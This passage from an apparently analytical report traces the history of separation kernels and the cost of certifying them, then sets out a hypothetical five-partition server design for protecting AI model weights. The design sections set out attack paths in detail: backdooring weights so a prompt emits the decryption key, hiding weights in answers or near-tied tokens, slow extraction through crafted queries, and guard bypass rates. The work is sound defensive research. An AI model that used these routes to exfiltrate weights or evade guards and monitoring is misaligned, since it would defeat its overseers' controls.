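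Formal approval took more than 18 months longer, and it covered only the separation of Top Secret networks from Secret ones. NetTop had to pass another accreditation before other intelligence agencies could use it. The officials in charge had never seen such a system, and their criteria did not suit a computer that ran several operating systems at once.

Central Command's users liked NetTop, but its support staff were less enthusiastic. The NSA had not initially arranged round-the-clock support. When one copy of Windows crashed, an experienced operator pressed the PC's reset button out of habit and shut down every virtual machine on it.

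Hewlett-Packard licensed NetTop in November 2002, and Trusted Computer Solutions, a smaller firm specializing in government security, followed about two years later. By 2008 the intelligence agencies used several thousand NetTop systems daily. The NSA had hoped that ordinary businesses would buy far more and bring the price down. But both licensees sold mainly to defense and intelligence customers and depended on income from services, so they had little reason to make a cheap product, and the price did not fall as hoped. The NSA itself bought few because NetTop did not fit the terms of its outsourced computer support. The agency continued the work in a successor project called the High Assurance Platform.

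One offshoot of NetTop is close to what an AI company needs for research tooling, which people want to use before anyone has had time to review it. Managers at the NSA wanted to use a program of doubtful origin, and the normal review was so slow that they considered installing it anyway. The NetTop team put the program in a virtual machine between two virtual firewalls, which let it answer users' queries but kept it from reaching the working network.

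### Green Hills' move toward businesses

Green Hills Software (2008) announced its EAL6+ certificate and the launch of a new company, INTEGRITY Global Security, on the same day. It proposed INTEGRITY for safe web browsing on corporate PCs, for important business servers and for government laptops. Unlike the MILS products that Meushaw and Simard described, INTEGRITY could run Windows and Linux in virtual machines.

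The announcement listed many existing uses, including bombers, fighters, military radios and medical devices, but no corporate network or data center. The certificate was also less useful to businesses than it sounded, because it applied to a PowerPC card, while office PCs and most servers used x86 processors. A corporate customer could have bought a closely related product from the same engineers, but NSA evaluators had not certified that product on the customer's hardware.

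Customers also had to pay for the software that ran on the kernel. *Separation Kernel*, a project description from the American verification company Galois, calls both the unit cost and the development cost of separation-kernel applications "prohibitive". Galois built a Linux-based environment where developers could try out an application before choosing a kernel. Developers could then show customers a working demonstration for little more than the cost of their own time.

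### Which explanations fit

High-assurance code is expensive. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that published projects often need 3 to 10 lines of proof for each line of code, and seL4's first proof needed about 19. Published labor figures for that proof range from 11 to 25 person-years for 8,500 lines of code. If a person-year costs $200,000, the proof cost $260 to $590 per line of code, or $2 million to $5 million for the kernel.

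A large computer maker could easily have paid that for the kernel, so separation kernels more likely stayed in a small market because of the price of verifying everything else on the machine. At the same rates, NVIDIA's open kernel driver would cost $240 million to $550 million to verify, and probably more, because proofs tend to grow faster than the code they cover.

Jon Rolf, a former director of NIAP, told Daly (2026) that a vendor may also spend hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, or even about a million, to keep its products certified. He gave the example of phone makers, who release a new product every six months. An aircraft program can spread the cost over the many years it uses the same processor card, but a PC maker would have to pay again for each new model.

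Before NetTop, companies had tried to combine Microsoft's applications with high-assurance operating systems, but the results were too slow and awkward for most users. NetTop ran Windows well, and because it ran on Linux, it could use Linux's drivers and avoid the driver shortage common to specialized kernels. It still sold only a few thousand copies, so speed and driver support were not enough to win customers.

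A fixed configuration was inconvenient too. Meushaw and Simard admit that the first NetTop was as inflexible as the separate machines it replaced. In 2003 their team demonstrated a system meant to let an analyst set up a private network of virtual machines for a working group within minutes, without an administrator's help. It relied on a central service that could create and connect virtual machines on request. In a partitioned system, such a service would be part of the trusted computing base.

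Buyers' incentives probably mattered more than these technical limits. Meushaw and Simard say government users were unwilling to pay extra for assurance. An earlier NSA product, the Fortezza encryption card, had already lost to cheaper and more convenient alternatives. Commercial buyers had even less reason to pay, since a company that loses its customers' data often bears only part of the damage.

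The history of CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness, supports this explanation. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) describes tests in which researchers fed random programs to several compilers. They found hundreds of bugs in the mainstream compilers and only a handful in CompCert, all in a part its developers had not yet verified. CompCert needs no special drivers or fixed schedule, and its benefits are easy to demonstrate. Yet the industrial users the National Academies mention are Airbus and a few other companies.

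### American policy and European certificates

After the NSA withdrew the SKPP in 2011, vendors lost their main reason to seek a high-level American certificate. Germany continued to issue certificates, to PikeOS at EAL5+ in 2022 and to L4Re at EAL4+ in April 2026.

The change in American policy therefore explains why the public certificates for INTEGRITY-178B stop in 2011, but not why the market was small. NetTop had already failed to attract businesses by 2008, when the NSA was still certifying separation kernels. European vendors could get certificates throughout the following decade, yet PikeOS is still best known for its use in aircraft and other embedded systems. The comparison with Europe is imperfect, because American defense agencies are such large customers that their policy affects European vendors too.

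Recognition of European certificates in the United States is still unsettled. Rolf said his main challenge in his last three years at NIAP was fitting the European Union's new certification scheme into the older international agreement on mutual recognition.

### How fast the software changes

A product that changes every week is hard to certify. Rolf asked which version of a constantly changing cloud service an evaluator should choose. Evaluators of the software that serves an AI model face the same question.

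The intervals between certified kernels are long:

| Kernel | What changed between certificates | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| INTEGRITY-178B | New release on the same PowerPC card | 28 months |
| PikeOS 4.2 | Version 4.2.2 to version 4.2.4 | About 4 years |
| PikeOS 5.1.3 | Extra drivers and support code for one NXP processor line | 12 months |

Suppose an AI company updates its inference engine every two weeks and its accelerator driver every three months. In the 28 months between the two INTEGRITY-178B releases, the company would install about 60 versions of the engine and nine of the driver. A researcher who edits an analysis script ten times a day would make several thousand changes in that time.

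Most of these changes do not affect the kernel, which can stay the same when a notebook or job scheduler is updated. The NetTop team switched between wired connections, modems and wireless cards without changing the virtual machine that encrypted the traffic, so nobody had to evaluate the encryption again. An AI company could likewise update research tooling behind a guard without a new evaluation.

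The inference engine and accelerator driver are harder to deal with because they handle the weights and change often. Evaluating each version in the traditional way would leave the company years behind. It could instead leave both components unverified and rely on the guard to stop theft, or it could stop updating them. RAND chose fixed software for its proposed inference data centers, which is reasonable for a finished model with a narrow purpose. A company that competes on the speed and price of its models would find fixed software much harder to accept.

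The kernel still has to change occasionally, mostly because of hardware. Each new generation of servers needs new support code, and a newly discovered processor flaw may need a fix at short notice. These changes are rare enough for a small team to manage.

### One buyer with thousands of identical servers

The NSA needed a commercial market because its own purchases were too small to bring down the price. If a maker sells 5,000 machines, a $5 million proof adds $1,000 to the cost of each, about the price of an office PC. The same proof adds only $50 per machine across 100,000 servers, which is trivial next to the price of a server full of accelerators.

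AWS has already done this by paying for the proof of its isolation engine and installing the engine on its own Graviton5 servers. An AI company with a large fleet could do the same without persuading anyone else to buy the product. It doesn't need to run Windows, and it could support only a few server models, whereas a vendor of office software has to support whatever hardware its customers own.

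Such a company also has a stronger incentive than most buyers did in 2008, because its weights are among its most valuable property. But a state that steals a frontier model may use it to harm people outside the company. The company would not bear all of that damage, so it may still spend less on prevention than the total risk justifies.

The organizational problems would remain. NetTop had a powerful sponsor, customers with extremely valuable secrets and software that worked, but its first approval for classified use still took more than three and a half years. Meushaw and Simard blame the culture of two groups inside the NSA. Security specialists distrusted a product built from commercial parts, and contracting staff were unused to licensing technology to outside companies. An AI company has less bureaucracy, but its researchers may resist anything that slows them down, and the staff who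 run its clusters would need training and support from the first day.

### Proofs written by AI

Writing proofs about software takes much less effort than it did when people wrote the seL4 proofs by hand. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with Theorem, a formal methods company. Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software. The 180 million lines of proof average nearly 1.5 million per library, which is comparable with all the seL4 proofs put together.

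Nobody has to read those lines, because a computer checks them. People do have to read the specification, since a correct proof of the wrong property protects nothing. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, give a good idea of how much reading is left. Their system at Google DeepMind verified the main security properties of the software library behind the Signal messaging app:

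1. An AI agent, guided by people, writes a specification of what the code must do.
2. A separate formal model defines what each machine instruction does.
3. A team of AI agents searches for proofs without human help.
4. The proof checker Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid and it proves the approved specification.

The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and instruction definitions that people have to trust. The trusted part is more than twice as long as the seL4 kernel, so checking it takes a lot of work. AI has made the proof cheap enough that reviewing the specification could cost more than producing the proof.

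The DeepMind proofs apply to machine code, so they do not rely on a trustworthy compiler. They also cover 64-bit Arm, for which the seL4 team lists no binary proof. Similar methods might produce one, but they would need a larger model of the processor because a kernel, unlike a messaging library, changes memory tables and handles interrupts.

Chaudhuri and colleagues also verified Signal's code without modifying it. The National Academies had warned in 2025 that formal methods work best on software designed with proof in mind and are hard to apply to older code. An AI company has a lot of older code, so this result matters more to it than a proof of a new program written to be verified.

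Even so, starting from scratch can take little time and money. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person with consumer AI subscriptions built a complete stack in five weeks, from an application down to a chip design ready for manufacture. The layers are verified to different grades. The earlier verified systems that the paper compares the stack with took expert teams years to build.

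Galois aims to verify a small but awkward part of Linux, the roughly 1,200 lines that establish a connection in WireGuard, a widely used program for encrypted networking. The project, *High Voltage*, is linked to RAND's CAST center. If the attempt falls short, Galois plans to document exactly where the tools and AI models failed. An AI company verifying its own guard would be working at about the same scale.

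The inference engine is a much larger target, and Keystone, a research project funded by the British government research agency ARIA, is working on it. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), Keystone aims to produce software for serving language models with machine-checked guarantees, including isolation between customers who share an accelerator. Inference has an unusually clear specification for such a large program, because a known mathematical function determines each next token from the weights and the preceding text.

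That specification would not be enough to protect the weights. A program can calculate every token correctly and also leak the weights, so the company would need a separate proof of confidentiality. The specification would also have to rule out hiding data in the choice between nearly tied tokens.

If AI systems can repair a proof whenever the code changes, a company could require a valid proof for each new version of its engine and still change the engine every two weeks. That would remove much of the conflict between assurance and speed, at least for properties that stay the same between versions. When a new feature needs a new specification, people would still have to decide what the software should be allowed to do.

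Government certification will not speed up as quickly. Rolf hopes AI will eventually let evaluators keep an assessment up to date as a product changes, but said in July 2026 that they were "not there". He also doubted that government evaluators could handle the coming rush of products with new encryption. So the delay between repairing a kernel and certifying the repair would remain.

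## Separating weight-handling code from research tooling: a worked design

AI-written proofs are making small components much easier to verify. An AI company would benefit most from this if it arranged its servers so that the secrecy of the weights depended mainly on small components. Rockwell Collins, an avionics company now part of Collins Aerospace, designed a device on this principle in the 2000s.

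### The Turnstile guard

Turnstile passes messages between a secret network and a less secret one. Bortz, Greve and colleagues (2007), in *Turnstile*, describe how it divides the work among three kinds of hardware:

- Three small Linux computers handle the network connections and run any software the customer adds.
- Three "guard data movers" carry messages between the Linux computers and a central processor, which configures them at start-up.
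- The central processor decides which messages may pass.

The central processor is the AAMP7G, which has a separation kernel in its microcode, the lowest-level program inside the chip. In May 2005 the NSA certified it to process everything from unclassified to top secret codeword data at the same time. Wilding explains in *Using Formal Methods in a Security Certification* (2006) that the proof behind the certificate used a model that matched the microcode line for line.

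On this processor, one partition checks messages going to the less secret network and another checks messages going the other way. Start-up, audit and health monitoring each have their own partitions, so a bug in the audit code can't change a decision about a message. In the Rockwell Collins patent *Evaluatable high-assurance guard for security applications*, Hardin, Greve and colleagues (2009) point out that only the code in the guard partition then needs evaluation at the highest level. The patent's guard takes a message from one mailbox, checks its length and format, and copies it to a second mailbox only if it is well formed.

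Turnstile's rules combine simple tests on a message's labels. For example, a rule might pass only top secret messages marked as releasable to Australia. A 1-kilobyte message takes at most 40 milliseconds to get through and a 20-kilobyte message at most 80, not counting time spent in the customer's own software. Most answers from a language model are shorter than 20 kilobytes, so an AI company could tolerate a similar delay.

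Rockwell Collins kept Turnstile's network software off the guard's processor, even though the NSA had certified that processor to keep partitions apart. Turnstile therefore uses both separate machines and partitions. It also depends on correct labels, so the guard will pass a secret message if a compromised program on the secret network labels it as harmless. A guard on an AI host has a similar weakness, because a well-formed answer can contain hidden pieces of the weights.

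### Five partitions on one server

The following hypothetical design applies Turnstile's arrangement to an AI server whose accelerators can hold a whole one-terabyte model, so the server never has to exchange weights with other servers. Each partition has its own processor cores.

| Partition | What runs in it | What it can read |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Disk and network drivers | Encrypted weights |
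| Loader | A small program that obtains the key and decrypts the weights | The key and the weights |
| Serving | Inference engine, accelerator driver and accelerators | The weights, prompts and answers |
| Guard | Format checks, a rate limit and a log | Prompts and answers |
| Research | Notebooks, evaluation harnesses, job scheduler, debuggers | Prompts, answers and research code |

The design places the driver with the weights because today's accelerators do not protect the weights from it. The loader gets its decryption key as Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe. It sends an outside key service an attestation document containing a temporary public key. The service checks the document and encrypts the decryption key so that only the loader can read it.

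The kernel permits ten of the twenty possible flows:

| From | To storage | To loader | To serving | To guard | To research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | – | Encrypted weights, key service's reply | No | No | Network traffic |
| Loader | No | – | Decrypted weights | One key request per start-up | No |
| Serving | No | No | – | Answers | No |
| Guard | Key request, encrypted log | No | Prompts | – | Answers |
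| Research | Network traffic | No | No | Prompts | – |

Each of the other ten would create a risk or serve no purpose:

| Blocked flow | Reason |
|---|---|
| Storage to serving | An attacker on the network could attack the accelerator driver without going through the guard. |
| Storage to guard | The integrator fixes the guard's settings in advance, so it needs no input from the network. |
| Loader to storage | A compromised loader could send the key or the decrypted weights to the network. |
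| Loader to research | Research tooling does not need the raw weights. |
| Serving to storage | Weights could reach the network without passing the rate limit. The price is that the engine cannot save crash reports to disk. |
| Serving to loader | A compromised engine could attack the program that holds the key. The price is that changing models requires a restart. |
| Serving to research | Answers could skip the guard. |
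| Guard to loader | The loader has no use for prompts, and a hostile prompt might exploit a bug in it. |
| Research to loader | An attacker in the tooling could attack the loader directly. |
| Research to serving | Malformed prompts could reach the engine, and a debugger could attach to it. |

A compromised loader could hide a 32-byte key in its key request, so the guard accepts only one request per start-up, which the loader must send before it has received any key. The server also wipes the loader's and accelerators' memory at every restart, so no key remains from the previous run.

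### An ordinary request

Suppose a researcher wants to test the model on a set of exam questions:

1. The evaluation harness in the research partition sends a question to the guard as a list of tokens.
2. The guard checks that every token is valid and that the prompt is not too long, then passes it to the serving partition.
3. The inference engine runs the model on the accelerators and sends the answer to the guard.
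4. The guard checks the answer's format, logs the exchange and holds the answer until the rate limit allows it through.
5. The harness receives the answer and scores it.

With a limit of 20 kilobits per second, the guard can pass about 1,200 tokens per second. A test that generates 10 million tokens would then take 2.3 hours, instead of the 17 minutes it could take on a server producing 10,000 tokens per second. The company could avoid most of this delay by scoring answers inside the serving partition and releasing only the totals, which Thiergart and colleagues recommend to save bandwidth.

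### What an attacker gets from each partition

An attacker who compromises the research partition can read the research code and notes, send prompts and collect answers, but cannot read the weights. Losing the code and notes is still serious, because an important research secret may be only a few lines of code. RAND says that protecting such insights from the most capable states could require isolated facilities and restrictions on remote work and travel. The five-partition design doesn't provide that level of protection.

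**Storage.** The attacker can interrupt the service and copy the encrypted weights, which are useless until somebody steals the key.

An attacker who compromises the loader gets the key and the decrypted weights, but can send the weights only to the serving partition. The key is easier to steal because it fits in one short answer. The attacker could alter the weights so that a particular prompt makes the model output the key. Anyone who also had the encrypted files could then decrypt the whole model.

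The company should therefore limit how fast encrypted weights can leave the building and make the loader small enough to verify. Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect a well-designed loader to work with many models and rarely need changes. For especially risky models, they also suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

**Serving.** The attacker can read all the weights but can send them out only through the guard. At 20 kilobits per second, leaking the model would take nearly 13 years, or 19 months if the attacker first compressed it eightfold. A thousand such servers could leak the uncompressed model in five days, so the company also needs a rate limit for the whole site. The attacker could also sabotage research by changing the model's answers.

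An attacker who compromises the guard can read prompts and answers and turn off the rate limit, but can't reach the weights without also controlling the serving partition. An attacker who controls both can copy the weights out as fast as the network allows, though a hardware limit outside the server would slow the transfer.

Separate servers could also check samples of the answers for hidden data. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that different teams could run several of these servers in isolation from one another. The servers' code can be simple because it doesn't have to be fast, and they could use ordinary processors instead of accelerators.

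An attacker who breaks the kernel itself gets everything on the server, because the kernel enforces every blocked flow.

### How much code the company still has to trust

The amount of trusted software depends on what the company wants to guarantee. These are rough estimates for the invented design, assuming that it runs on seL4 and that the guard and loader are small:

| Goal | Software that must work correctly | Approximate size |
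|---|---|---|
| Research tooling cannot read the weights directly | Kernel and start-up code | Under 15,000 lines |
| Weights cannot leave faster than the limit | Kernel, start-up code, guard and loader | About 20,000 lines |
| Answers contain no stolen weights | All of the above and the whole serving partition | Millions of lines |

The hardware has to work too, including the IOMMU that confines the accelerators.

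The separation kernel greatly reduces the code that has to keep research tooling away from the weights, but not the code that handles the weights in plaintext. That code includes an operating system, the inference engine and the accelerator driver, and an attacker needs only one suitable flaw in it to read the weights. The company would then depend on the guard and the site-wide limit to keep the attacker from getting the weights out.

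### Similar designs from AI companies and institutes

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a trusted loader that presents itself as a "virtual accelerator" to a mostly untrusted inference server. This exposes the weights to less code than the five-partition design, in which the whole engine can read them. But the loader has to operate the real accelerator, so the driver presumably remains on the trusted side.

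Anthropic describes this work as early and does not say how large the loader is. The company relies on cloud providers to secure the hypervisor. It may later limit the bandwidth of servers that hold plaintext weights, or require approval from a safety classifier before the model runs.

Other designs accept a large trusted part. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a company can treat the entire virtual machine as trusted, but that this exposes the machine's operating system and services to attack. *CloakLM* (2026) trusts the entire virtual machine, including all the serving software, and scrambles the layout of the weights in accelerator memory to hinder attackers who read that memory from outside.

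In May 2026 Anthropic was skeptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, it had built prototype high-security environments and was running workloads in them to measure the loss in productivity. It had not focused on physical security to match, but it planned to deploy inference systems in isolated environments soon. It had also built a prototype that checks whether the outputs of its production service come from a particular set of weights, which is close to the check an output guard needs.

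MATS, a research training program, reports that Lisa Thiergart's company is prototyping mock SL5 data centers with frontier AI companies. None of these descriptions mentions a separation kernel, so the evidence for using one on an AI host still comes from other fields.

### Fine-tuning and interpretability

The five-partition design suits researchers who only need answers from the model. Fine-tuning and interpretability need access to the weights or activations, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave both kinds of work out of their reference design.

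Fine-tuning produces new weights that the company has to save, but the serving partition has no path to storage. Adding one would undermine the design, even if the serving partition encrypted everything it sent, because a compromised engine could encrypt the original weights with a key the attacker knew, and nobody could detect this from the encrypted file. A safer option would be to give the serving partition its own disk, which no other partition can read. Staff could then carry the new weights to other servers on encrypted disks.

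Interpretability produces too much data to send through the guard. At 20 kilobits per second, sending the activations for a single token in the earlier example, which total 3.3 megabytes, would take 22 minutes.

The company could handle this work in three ways:

| Approach | Cost to researchers | What a hostile script could do |
|---|---|---|
| Run signed research code in the serving partition | Waiting for tests and approval after every change | Read all the weights and try to hide them in its results |
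| Offer a fixed set of queries | No experiments that the designers did not anticipate | Combine permitted queries to extract data slowly |
| Work on smaller models outside | Results may not hold for the large model | Steal only the smaller model |

Thiergart and colleagues choose signed code for models that need SL5 protection. If testing and signing took four hours, a researcher could try two versions of a script in a working day instead of ten. *vCDS*, by Daughety, Pendleton and colleagues, proposes a system built on seL4 for sharing data between security levels. It makes a related argument for bringing the code to the data, because moving large data sets through existing guards makes processing too slow.

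Queries work well for routine experiments. For example, a researcher could submit 1,000 labeled prompts and ask how accurately a simple classifier can recover the labels from the model's activations. Only the accuracy figure would leave the partition. Standard fine-tuning could work similarly. Researchers would supply the data and settings for an approved training program. An attacker who controlled the research tooling could still submit poisoned training data, so the company would have to screen submitted data.

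More flexible queries are harder to make safe. Suppose researchers can choose a list of numbers, multiply it entry by entry with one row of a weight matrix, and get back the sum. Like the identity matrix in the composition attack, a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere reveals the weights, but one at a time. At 100 queries per second, an attacker could copy a matrix with 16,384 rows and columns in 31 days. The guard should therefore count query results toward the rate limit, and the designers should prefer queries that return averages over many prompts.

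Researchers have the most freedom with smaller models, but to learn why the largest model behaves as it does, they will eventually have to study that model. A sensible routine would be to develop a method on a small model, use queries for common measurements on the large one, and submit signed code only for experiments that queries cannot handle.

Even this routine could take too much time. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart warned that the extreme compartmentalization typical of secret government programs would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. Anthropic's prototypes could help determine how much productivity would be lost, but its October update included no figures.

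### Shared or separate servers

The company could instead put the research and storage partitions on their own servers and leave only the loader and serving partitions on the server with the accelerators. The guard would become a small machine between these servers and the accelerator server, like Turnstile.

| Problem | All five roles on one server | Research, storage and guard on separate machines |
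|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the separation kernel | Research tooling can read the weights | An attacker must first get into the weight server over the network |
| Leaks through caches and memory | Possible between research tooling and weights | None between research tooling and weights |
| Flaw in the serving software | Weights can leak through answers | Weights can leak through answers |
| Remaining shared equipment | Power supply, cooling, management controller | Network, and possibly management systems and power |
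| Extra hardware | None | Some ordinary servers and a guard machine |

Separate servers are the better choice for most AI companies. The extra machines would cost little compared with the accelerators. Sending a prompt over a local network typically takes under a millisecond, which is negligible when the model takes seconds to answer.

Comer and Young (2026) would go further. Their *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* presents a study of how to protect an AI data center from a state. They conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose system "has limited upside" and choose custom equipment with fixed software and no networking. Their slides don't give the detailed analysis behind this judgment, and few researchers could work with such equipment. Still, a five-partition server that runs Linux and ordinary research tools is the kind of system they advise against.

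A separation kernel would still be useful where programs have to share a machine:

- The loader and the accelerator driver both have to work with the accelerators, so a partition is the practical way to keep the key away from the driver.
- The guard needs audit and monitoring code, and partitions keep that code from interfering with its decisions.
- Signed interpretability code has to run on the server that holds the weights. If the accelerators can pass it activations through a controlled channel, it can run in its own partition, without access to the key or the network.
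- A small site may have room for only one server, much like an aircraft.
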